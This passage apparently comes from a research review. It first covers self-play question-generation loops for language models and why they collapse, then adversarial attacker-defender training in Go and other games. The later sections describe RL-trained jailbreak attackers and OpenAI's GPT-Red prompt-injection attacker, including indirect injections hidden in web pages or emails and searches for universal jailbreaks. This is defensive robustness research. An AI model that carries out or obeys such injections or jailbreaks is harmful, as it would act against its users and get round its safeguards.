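Here p is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one. Suppose six answers are 12, three are 18 and one is 24. Then p is 0.6 and the reward is 0.8. The reward would be 1 if five of the answers were 12, and 0 if all ten were. The aim is to find questions at the edge of the solver's ability. Training works by comparing successful answers with failed ones, and a solver that always succeeds or always fails doesn't produce both.

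After a few training steps, the question-asker writes 8,000 questions. The program keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers match, and trains the solver to give the most common answer. After three rounds of this, a model with four billion parameters gained an average of 6.49 points across seven maths benchmarks.

The gains did not last. In a longer run, the same model's average rose to 49.12% in the third round and fell to 46.52% in the fourth. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round. Wrong labels may explain part of the decline, since the majority answer became less reliable as the questions got harder. But the smallest model began to decline when about 71% of its labels were right, while the larger one kept improving until only 49% were. Huang and colleagues therefore suspected that a loss of diversity also contributed.

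### A committee with one member

Query by committee needs several models and an oracle, and R-Zero replaces both with repeated samples from one solver. This makes the loop easier to run, but a question that the solver gets wrong in the same way every time looks like an easy one. If the right answer is 12 and the solver answers 18 in all ten samples, the question gets no reward and the program discards it.

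A split vote is also ambiguous, because the problem may be hard or may leave out a necessary condition and so have no single answer. Better training can resolve the first kind of split but not the second, so faulty questions can keep earning rewards, like the coin-toss test described earlier.

Selvendran and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, tried a more varied committee of three solvers. They kept R-Zero's reward for uncertainty and added one for disagreement between the solvers. Two solvers were the same network sampled with different amounts of randomness, and the third came from another model family. If the first two each answer 12 in all ten attempts and the third answers 18 in all ten, the disagreement score is 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, although each solver's own answers show no uncertainty.

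The average score on three competition-level benchmarks was 1.34 points higher than R-Zero's, but the score on school-level problems was 0.60 points lower. The new version also had an extra round of question-asker training, so the disagreement reward may not account for the whole gain. It took about three times as much computing time, and Selvendran and Zhang did not test whether it prevents collapse over several rounds.

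### How the reward produces repetition

Suppose that 10% of the problems written by the model that sets questions are about dividing polynomials. These get an average reward of 0.8, and all other problems get 0.4. If each training step scales the share of each kind in proportion to its reward, the odds of a polynomial problem double at every step. Its share rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and then 78%. Real training is less regular, but it also makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely.

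The solver then practises mostly on polynomials. As it improves, its answers begin to agree and the reward for those problems drops, which should push the question-asker towards something new. But by then the question-asker seldom writes anything else, and training can only reward questions it has written. Changing a number or leaving out a condition in a polynomial problem may also be enough to make the solver's answers disagree again, which would raise the reward again.

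*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) also points out that, without outside correction, a model that sets questions is biased from the start towards tidy, familiar tasks like those in its original training data, and away from rare but demanding ones.

R-Zero also lacks the fresh random tests and the permanent record of past tests that Bongard and Lipson's algorithm uses. Each question-setting model in R-Zero starts from the previous one and has no record of earlier questions.

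R-Zero penalises repetition within a batch. It groups questions with similar wording, using a standard measure of word overlap called BLEU, and subtracts the group's share of the batch from each question's reward. If 44 of 128 questions are in one group, each loses 0.34. Removing this penalty lowered the average maths score from 49.07% to 45.76%.

But a model can avoid most of the penalty by rephrasing its questions. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, used a stronger language model to sort 200 of R-Zero's fifth-round training questions by the underlying task. The three largest types made up 59.5% of the sample. The largest had 44 questions, which the word-overlap method had split into 22 groups. If each group contained two questions, the penalty would be only 0.016 per question.

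### Banning words at random

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, ran a version of R-Zero for five rounds with models of four and eight billion parameters. Most of the stagnation set in between the first and second rounds. An estimate of the number of distinct kinds of question stopped changing, as did a measure of how much the questions could teach. Word overlap between questions stayed flat throughout, so it did not reveal the stagnation. A common measure of novelty, the share of questions whose meaning was not close to that of any earlier question, did not reveal it either.

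The questions also became too easy. One was how many batches it takes to bake 60 cookies on five trays that hold 12 each. A question is too easy to use for training if the solver's consistency on it is above 0.7, and average consistency rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the larger one. In the last round, only 6.4% of the larger model's questions were in the useful range. This resembles disengagement, because a model that gets no reward for nearly all of its questions has little to learn from.

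The remedy, vocabulary dropout, bans a random 15% or 25% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the question-asker can use. It draws a new selection for every batch and exempts the tokens needed for formatting. The question-asker can work around any particular ban, but it can't rely on one fixed template. In the final round, question-askers under the 25% ban used 36% to 52% more distinct tokens than those with the full vocabulary.

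| Average on six maths benchmarks (%) | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| Loop with full vocabulary | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| Loop with 15% of tokens banned | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| Loop with 25% of tokens banned | 36.5 | 43.8 |

The larger model hardly improved without dropout and gained most from the stronger ban, which harmed the smaller model. These results are averages over three runs, and some of the individual scores are noisy. For example, the larger model's score on one set of competition problems rose from 40.8% to 51.7%, but the first figure has a standard error of 7.7 points.

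In a separate experiment, Dineen and colleagues took the final questions from each of the larger model's runs and kept only those whose answers an outside model confirmed. They then trained a new four-billion-parameter model on each run's questions. The model trained on questions written under the 25% ban averaged 41.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on questions written with the full vocabulary. This suggests that the benefit came from better questions and not only from the interaction between the two models.

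By the fifth round, the larger question-asker's own answers were right less often with dropout (32.4%) than without it (38.0%). But with dropout it produced about twice as many usable problems with correct answers, 325 compared with 163, because far more of its questions were suitably difficult.

### Rewarding neglected topics

Another approach is to keep count of the topics. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, divided about 12,500 existing maths problems into 128 groups by meaning, using a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers. The method, called Prism, assigns each new question to the nearest group and pays more for groups that have had few recent questions:

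reward = difficulty score × (1 + 5 × e<sup>−n / a</sup>)

Here n is the recent count for the question's group and a is the average count for all groups. The difficulty score is 1 when 75% of the solver's answers agree, and 0 when fewer than 50% or more than 90% do. When the difficulty score is 1, a question in an empty group earns 6, one in an average group earns 2.84, and one in a group with 50 times the average count earns about 1. Because the two parts are multiplied, a question on a rare topic earns nothing if it is too easy or too hard.

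The counts carry over from round to round, unlike R-Zero's penalty. Each new question-asker also starts as a copy of the latest solver instead of continuing from the previous question-asker.

The untrained model's questions covered 89 of the 128 groups. R-Zero's covered 65, and one group held 951 questions, nearly 50 times the average. Almost all of those 951 asked when one polynomial divides another, with small changes to the polynomials from one question to the next. Prism's questions covered 107 groups, but this figure may overstate their variety, because Prism's reward uses the same groups as the measurement.

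Prism scored higher than R-Zero on all seven maths benchmarks. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, it scored 81.02% against R-Zero's 79.60%, a difference of about seven problems. Using only the topic reward gave 80.46%, while using only solver copying lowered the score to 79.12%.

The result depends on the weight of the topic reward, which is 5 in the formula. With a weight of 1 or 8, Prism did worse than R-Zero on the same benchmark. Mishra describes rerunning R-Zero under matched conditions, but the listed scores are identical to those Huang and colleagues published, so the comparison may mix different evaluation settings.

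### Checking what enters the training data

Dropout and Prism make questions more varied but do not make the answers more reliable. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied reliability with a task that has an oracle. The question-asker writes a short Python program and an input, and the solver predicts the output. The same language model plays both roles.

The researchers varied three things:

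- **The check on training data:** When it was on, a program entered the data only if it ran twice and gave the same output both times. When it was off, any readable proposal could enter.
- **The solver's reward:** The solver earned a reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other answers. If 12 of its 16 answers were the same, each of those 12 earned 0.75, right or wrong.
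- **The question-asker's reward:** This was 1 minus the solver's success rate. The system measured success against either the true output or the output that the question-asker had claimed.

They ran seven combinations on Python and on a much simpler language with 15 operations, in which every valid program produces a single whole number.

| Question-asker's standard | Solver's standard | Data check | Python accuracy | Simple-language accuracy |
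|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 71% | 61% |
| True output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Own claim | True output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

Accuracy before training was about 14% on Python and 53% on the simple language. The solver improved with the check on, even when its reward didn't depend on whether its answers were correct. Without the check, every Python run collapsed, including those that rewarded correct answers.

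The collapses had two causes. A solver rewarded for agreement can get the maximum reward by giving the same wrong answer every time, and within about 200 steps it was doing almost that. A solver rewarded for true answers failed because the data filled with programs whose output can't be predicted, for instance because it depends on a random ordering.

Programs in the simple language cannot have unpredictable outputs, and solvers trained on it with rewards for true answers stayed near their starting level even without the check. Pu and colleagues conclude that the check matters more than the reward. The Python results support this, but the results in the simple language show that rewarding true answers can prevent collapse when every question has a definite answer.

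A check that admitted some faulty programs still helped, as long as it didn't admit too many. In runs that rewarded agreement, Python accuracy was 65.1% when the check admitted 20% of the faulty programs, but fell to 0.4% when it admitted 40%. A broader average that included other tasks didn't show this collapse, because it was still slightly above its starting level at 40%.

### Why true answers can speed up collapse

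When the check was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement, the Python run collapsed faster if the question-asker's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They argue that a question-asker rewarded this way concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, where the solver can most easily settle on one answer. That answer can be wrong, because the solver's reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

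The solver never receives the question-asker's information. The reward formula also gives the question-asker no incentive to stop, because it gets the full reward of 1 when the solver is always wrong.

The evidence for the paradox is limited. Both Python runs ended near zero, so they differed only in how quickly they got there. On the simple language, the run with true outputs ended at 38% and the other at 18%, whereas one might expect the reverse if true outputs made collapse worse overall. The table also gives only one result for each combination and doesn't show how much repeated runs would vary.

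A strict check on proposals does not ensure that the question-setting model keeps producing new questions. Late in training with such a check, fewer than 1% of its proposals entered the training data, and progress stopped once the solver had exhausted the stored questions. Loosening the check after 150 steps to admit 5% of faulty programs did not help. Accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% under the strict check.

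### Combining the remedies

R-Zero's questions become less valid as well as less varied. Li and colleagues found that the share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero's filter made this worse because it favors questions that split the solver's answers, and faulty questions often do. Only about 28% of the fifth-round questions that passed the filter were valid.

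To measure how much invalid questions harm training, researchers trained one model on 1,273 questions, 507 of which were invalid, and another on the same set with those 507 repaired. The model trained on the repaired set had an average maths score of 49.91%, compared with 46.54% for the other model.

R-Quest first teaches the solver to reject invalid questions, using examples labelled by a stronger model. During the loop, it discards a question if the solver rejects it in most of nine responses. To detect repetition, a frozen copy of the original model compares each question with eight others from the batch. If any of them is the same type of problem, the question gets no reward. A question whose type makes up 10% of the batch passes this test about 43% of the time, compared with 6% for a type that makes up 30%.

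After ten rounds, R-Quest scored 5.75 points above the untrained model on seven maths benchmarks, while R-Zero scored 11.57 points below it. R-Quest also beat two other recent remedies, but only by about two points at each method's best score.

Repetition may not be the only limit on these loops. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) kept R-Zero's word-overlap penalty but replaced majority voting with a judge model that trains alongside the other two models. This system improved for ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked after two in the same study. With a frozen judge, progress levelled off after about three rounds. But the judge had learned from outside data before the loop began, so the system had information that R-Zero lacked.

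### Which remedies were tested outside the loop?

All six studies measured the solver on tasks that the question-asker had not written:

| Remedy | Held-out tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Three solvers | Four maths benchmarks | Higher on three, lower on one |
| Vocabulary dropout | Six maths benchmarks and four others | Up to 4.4 points higher in maths, and higher on three of the four others |
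| Topic reward (Prism) | Seven maths benchmarks | Higher than R-Zero on all seven |
| Check on training data | Predicting outputs, predicting inputs and writing code | Improvement on all three with the check, collapse without it |
| Validity and novelty checks (R-Quest) | 12 benchmarks in maths, general reasoning and code | Higher average than R-Zero in all three areas |
| Trained judge (J-Zero) | 14 benchmarks, including open-ended writing | Higher average than R-Zero on tasks with and without checkable answers |

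Some of these tests were less independent than others. Mishra compared weights for the topic reward on MATH-500, then reported the best one on the same benchmark. Li and colleagues, and Chu and colleagues, chose which training round to report by its benchmark score, which can favour a lucky round. Dineen and colleagues avoided this by always reporting the last round.

The four other benchmarks are a stricter test of breadth, because the loop had trained only on maths. Compared with the ordinary loop, dropout raised the larger model's score by 10.1 points on a set of varied reasoning tasks, 5.0 on medical questions and 2.1 on graduate-level questions. It lowered the score by 4.5 points on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

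## Does training against an attacker fix weaknesses in general or only those it finds?

Training against an attacker usually fixes most of the failures the attacker finds, but it can leave others in place. The attacker may keep finding one kind of failure, so the defender never practises on the rest, or the defender may learn to resist only the attacks it has seen, however varied they were. In the terms used so far, the attacker is the question-asker, the defender is the model, and a test is an input meant to make the defender lose a game or misbehave.

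Suppose a system has ten kinds of weakness, and an attacker can exploit each in 100 ways. If the attacker finds only one kind and the defender learns to resist all 100 attacks on it, 900 of the 1,000 attacks still work. If the attacker finds one attack on each kind and the defender memorises just those ten, 990 still work. A more varied attacker would help in the first case, but in the second the defender has to get better at generalising.

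### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, plays far better than people. In 2023 researchers trained an attacker that beat it in 97% of games, although human amateurs can beat the attacker. They called the attack "cyclic" because it involves ring-shaped groups of stones, which KataGo misjudges.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to train this weakness away. They expected Go to be an easy case because the rules limit what an attacker can do, the defender is already superhuman, and people can quickly learn to deal with cyclic attacks.

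In each round, the defender first trained until its win rate against the latest attacker stopped rising. It played 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. The attacker then trained against a frozen copy of the improved defender. It could query the defender's network to predict the defender's moves but had no access to the network's weights.

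After nine rounds, the defender lost a low single-digit percentage of its games against the attackers it had trained on. Tseng and colleagues then tested it against the final round's attacker, which it had not trained on, and two attackers trained separately from the loop. The table shows how often each attacker won. "Visits" measure how far the defender searches ahead before each move, and 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

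| Attacker | Training compute, as a share of the defender's | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued through all nine rounds | 26% | — | 59% | 42% |
| New, started from an early attacker that did not yet use cyclic attacks | 5% | 81% | 4% | — |
| New, started from the original cyclic attacker | 9% | 91% | 5% | — |

The defence helped at 4,096 visits. The original attacker had won 97% of games against the undefended program at that level, while the two new attackers hardly ever won. But the attacker from the final round still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so the new attackers' failure at 4,096 visits does not mean that the weakness had gone.

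Both new attackers beat the defender with cyclic attacks, the only kind that attackers in the loop had used, so a lack of practice on other kinds of failure can't explain these losses. The new attacks differed from earlier ones in details such as the size and position of the stones inside the ring. A person who can deal with one version can almost certainly deal with them all, but the defender seems to have learned each version separately.

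The training also made the program weaker in ordinary play. When both used 4,096 visits per move, the original KataGo beat the final defender in 66% of games.

### Patching one attack at a time

KataGo's developer had been using a simpler defence since December 2022. Some of the program's practice games, at first 0.08%, started from positions based on the cyclic attack. The December 2023 version never lost to the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues trained two more attackers that beat it. One used a new version of the cyclic attack and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The other found a different kind of weakness and won 91% at 512 visits, after training with 6% as much compute as the defender.

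The developer then added positions from both attackers to the practice games. By May 2024 the first attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the second's from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues responded with another cyclic attacker, which won 75% of games against the May version at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Each patch worked against the attacks it was based on, but not against the next attacker.

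To test whether KataGo's type of neural network caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues also trained a program with a different type, a vision transformer. An attacker adapted to it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They now suspect self-play, because a program that practises only against itself may never meet the positions that expose its mistakes. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines the two types. According to Tseng and colleagues, it handles cyclic positions better than a similar-sized network of KataGo's type but is still vulnerable.

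### New attackers in other settings

New attackers have also beaten programs that trained with a wider range of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test on the fighting game Street Fighter. The test froze the strongest player from each of several training methods and trained a new opponent against it until the opponent stopped improving. The new opponents won between 90% and 100% of the time, including 94% against a player from league training, a method that uses a population of opponents.

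A system can do well against opponents in general and still lose to one trained to beat it, so the Core War experiments described earlier conflict less with the Street Fighter results than they seem to. In Core War, programs evolved against a succession of opponents went on to beat many unfamiliar ones, but people had written those unfamiliar programs without knowing which champions they would face. The Street Fighter opponents were a much harder test because they trained specifically against one frozen player.

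*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes adversarial training of a neural network that helps correct errors in a quantum computer. The training cut the original attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2% and lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary data from about 96% to 94.5%. Successful attacks on the main weak point fell by 96%. A new attacker, trained from scratch, then found the network's main weakness in a different place. The network had learned to protect the first weak point, but the first attacker had produced too few attacks elsewhere for it to learn to resist them.

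### Co-training language models

In attacker-defender co-training, both sides learn. For language models, the attacker is usually another language model that writes prompts meant to get a harmful answer. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues used this method in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (June 2026).

For each harmful request on a public list, their attacker writes eight prompts and the defender answers each one. A judge model, GPT-4.1, scores how far each answer fulfils the request. The training method, called GRPO, then compares each prompt with the others in its group. In its basic form, the calculation is:

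advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of the eight prompts score 1 and the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful prompts have an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Training makes prompts like the successful ones more likely. A new approach gets no higher score for being new, so the attacker tends to settle on a few that work, much as question-askers do in self-play.

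The attacker trains alone first. When both sides start untrained, the defender quickly gets ahead, because blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. The two sides then take turns, training for ten steps each. Half of the requests the defender trains on are harmless, and it earns a reward for answering them helpfully, so it can't succeed by refusing everything.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the defender, a version of Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters, on four public sets of attacks from outside the loop:

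| Attacks that succeeded (%) | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 |
| After training with a 7-billion-parameter attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 |
| After training with a 14-billion-parameter attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 |

The defender became more resistant to all four sets, so it had learned to block more than its own attacker's prompts. The larger attacker produced a better defender. Training against it cut successful attacks by at least three quarters on three of the sets, but by only 39% on DAN, a collection of prompts that people had used against chatbots. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow range may explain the difference. They stopped training once the attacker's success levelled off, because going further risked fitting the defender to that narrow range.

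Some of the extra resistance came from refusing more often. The defender trained with the larger attacker answered 88.8% of one set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 99.2% before training. On another such set, the rate fell only from 95.6% to 93.6%.

None of these benchmarks adapts to the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report training a new attacker against the finished model, so we can't tell from their results whether the model would resist one better than the Go program did.

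The researchers did try to make the attacks more varied. In a separate experiment, they trained three attackers against a fixed GPT-4.1, two of them with different methods meant to keep their choice of words unpredictable. One method raised a measure of variety in meaning from 0.30 to 0.34, but lowered the attacker's success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. The other changed neither by much. Reading samples, the researchers found that the first method had changed the surface of the attacks but not the underlying approach, as with the reworded maths problems in R-Zero. Since GPT-4.1 was not learning, an attacker's approach can become narrow even without co-training.

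### How much variety does an attacker lose?

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) replicated the narrowing with a different defender and a measure fixed in advance. Each of its three runs had 12 rounds, and each round updated the attacker twice and the defender once.

Tava calls the measure attack diversity retention. The trained and untrained attackers each write eight attacks for every request in a set of 26. Another model turns each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program calculates the average distance between the attacks written for the same request. The measure is:

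attack diversity retention = (d<sub>1</sub> + d<sub>2</sub> + … + d<sub>n</sub>) after training / (d<sub>1</sub> + d<sub>2</sub> + … + d<sub>n</sub>) before training

Here d<sub>1</sub> is the average distance for the first request, and so on. Suppose there are two requests, with average distances of 0.20 and 0.30 before training and 0.10 and 0.20 afterwards. The totals are 0.50 and 0.30, so the attacker has kept 60% of its original diversity.

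| After 12 rounds | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retained | 63% | 61% | 63% |
| Diversity retained, comparing attacks of similar length | 71% | 68% | 72% |
| Requests on which the first attack succeeded, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Requests on which the first attack succeeded, after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |

The second row matters because the attacks became longer during training, and longer attacks tend to score as more alike. Length therefore seems to explain part, but not all, of the loss of diversity. The decline was also uneven. In the first run, diversity was 41% above its starting level after one update and did not fall below the starting level until the ninth.

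The success rates in the table are against the original, untrained defender, so they show only that the attacker improved. During training, the attacker faced the current defender, and its typical success rate still rose from about 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three. After up to 11 updates, the defender had not learned to block even this narrowing set of attacks.

The study has several limits:

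- It has no comparison run with a fixed defender, so it can't show that co-training caused the narrowing.
- Tava decided when to stop partly for budget reasons, after seeing that diversity had dropped clearly below the chosen threshold of 75% in every run. This makes the final figures look more certain than they are.
- All three runs used the same 26 requests for measurement. Tava had set aside 380 others for a final test but did not use them.

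The measure also counts failed attacks. Nearly all the attacks failed before training, so much of the lost variety was among attacks that didn't work. An attacker can therefore score lower on this measure while finding more weaknesses than it did before training.

The three runs differed more in their successful attacks, which Tava sorted automatically into seven broad families. Across the runs, one family's share of successes rose from 14% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. At the final update, that family made up 79% of successes in the first run but 32% in the third, where three other families each had 17% or more. The runs lost similar amounts of diversity by the main measure, but the third would have given a defender practice against a much broader mix of successful attacks.

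### GPT-Red and its many defenders

OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, is a much larger attempt at co-training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that mainly produces prompt injections, which are inputs meant to make a model follow instructions it should ignore. They can be direct, coming from the user of a chat, or indirect, placed in material the model reads during a task, such as a web page or an email.

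For each attack, the training system picks a task, a defender and one place where GPT-Red may insert or change content. GPT-Red tries attacks on the defender, studies the responses and submits a final attack. GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid attack succeeds, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes its original task. The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI's reinforcement learning for its recent GPT-5 models.

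In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders, including some that were highly resistant to different kinds of attack. To see why this could help, suppose an attack works 90% of the time on one of nine defenders and 10% of the time on each of the others. Across all nine, it succeeds only 19% of the time on average, so the attacker can succeed much more often by finding an attack that suits each defender.

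An experiment with nine fixed defenders suggests that this happened. Wallace and colleagues took the attacks that an early version of GPT-Red had found for each defender and tried them on the other eight. The attacks often worked less well on those defenders, so the attacker had adapted to its targets. This is weaker evidence that the attacks on any one defender were varied, because an attacker that used only one attack on each defender, but a different one for each, could produce the same result. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's attacks were also diverse within a single task, but they judged this by reading examples and did not use a measure like Tava's.

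Comparing attackers gives better evidence that letting both sides learn is useful. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed language model, a fixed language model that could try out its attacks first, and an attacker that learned alongside the defender. On held-out tests, the defenders that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most resistant. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did worse against unfamiliar defenders than attackers that learned alongside one, and were more likely to repeat themselves.

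### What did GPT-5.6 learn to resist?

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, then tested the model in several ways. GPT-Red had also produced many of the test attacks, so "held-out" means something different in each row:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | What was new to the model | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks | The individual attacks, chosen from the more successful half | GPT-Red | Between just over 50% and 89% resisted, across these first three kinds of test |
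| Held-out datasets | One set of tasks from each domain, such as web search | No separate attacker named | As above |
| Held-out domain | All coding tasks in which the model acts on its own | No separate attacker named | As above |
| New search for attacks | Attacks that GPT-Red developed against GPT-5.6 itself | GPT-Red | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| 2025 competition | Attacks from outside OpenAI's training loop | People | None succeeded, after correction of one marking error |
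| Direct prompt injections | Five new sets of attacks and one older public set | GPT-Red for five, an outside benchmark for one | Large improvements over GPT-5.1 |

The held-out domain is a good test of whether the training generalizes, because GPT-5.6 had no attack training on coding tasks of this kind. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks there, so the training carried over to new situations. But this doesn't show that GPT-5.6 would resist a different style of attack, since GPT-Red probably wrote these attacks too.

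The human attacks are a more independent test because they don't share GPT-Red's patterns. But people wrote them in 2025 against earlier models, so a perfect score may partly mean the test has become too easy.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of one set of direct attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, but the two models differ in many other ways. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had one sixth as many failures as GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's benchmark for direct attacks, but GPT-5.5 had also trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. Training one copy of GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red's attacks and another without them would isolate their effect, but Wallace and colleagues report no such comparison.

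Of these tests, the new search comes closest to using a fresh attacker, since GPT-Red could try an attack on GPT-5.6, see what happened and revise it. But GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, not against GPT-5.6 itself. The old attackers in the Go study could also query the new defender while choosing their moves, and they still lost nearly every game. Attackers started winning again only after more training against that defender. The result of under 4% is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-5.6 would do against an attacker trained specifically to beat it.

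### Would a fresh attacker still succeed?

The case for broad training is partly that blocking a known attack takes relatively little computation. Over nine rounds of the Go study, training the defender took 282 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), while training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think that a Go program might become fully robust if it could train on enough different attacks, and that the main obstacle is the computation needed to find them. GPT-Red is an attempt to produce attacks on that scale. A language model might also generalise better than a Go program, because OpenAI trains its models to follow a general rule about whose instructions take priority. A model that applied this rule reliably would resist prompt injections it had never seen.

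However, Go also has a simple general rule. People can learn one defence that works against every cyclic attack, but the program did not learn it from nine rounds of examples. An attacker also has the advantage of moving second. It can train against the finished defender and needs only one attack that works, while the defender has to be ready for every possible attack. In Go, Street Fighter and the quantum error study, researchers trained new attackers against the finished system, and each time the attackers found a weakness.

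Both arguments can be right about the same system. Training can make most attacks fail while leaving a few that a determined attacker will find, so it is more useful to ask how much computing power it takes to find them. Tseng and colleagues define a system's training-compute robustness as the least computing power needed to train an attacker that beats it at a chosen rate, such as half the time. In the Go study, the final defender took about 28,300 GPU-days to train, counting all the earlier rounds. One of the new attackers took about 1,400 and won 81% of games against it when the defender searched with 512 visits. At that level of search, training an attacker to beat the defender half the time therefore takes at most 5% of the compute used to train the defender.

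This measure can show that a system is weak but can't prove that it is strong, because there may be an undiscovered attack that needs less compute. In three of the nine Go rounds, the attacker made little headway against its defender, which might have looked like a successful defence. The attacker from the final round later beat all three of those defenders. It is therefore safer to train several attackers from different starting points and report how their success changes as they use more compute. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 describes one such search, which used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to look automatically for universal jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many different requests. The amount of compute used is evidence of robustness only when combined with what the search found.

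The attacks that succeed after training can also show whether the defender or the training attacker was too narrow. If they are new versions of attacks from training, as the cyclic ones were, the defender has failed to generalise, and adding more kinds of attack may not help. If they exploit a different kind of weakness, as in the quantum error study, the training attacker was too narrow. Researchers could test for generalisation by leaving one family of attacks out of training and then training a new attacker to use only that family. If the new attacker needed far more compute to beat the trained defender than to beat an untrained one, the protection would have spread beyond the attacks in training.
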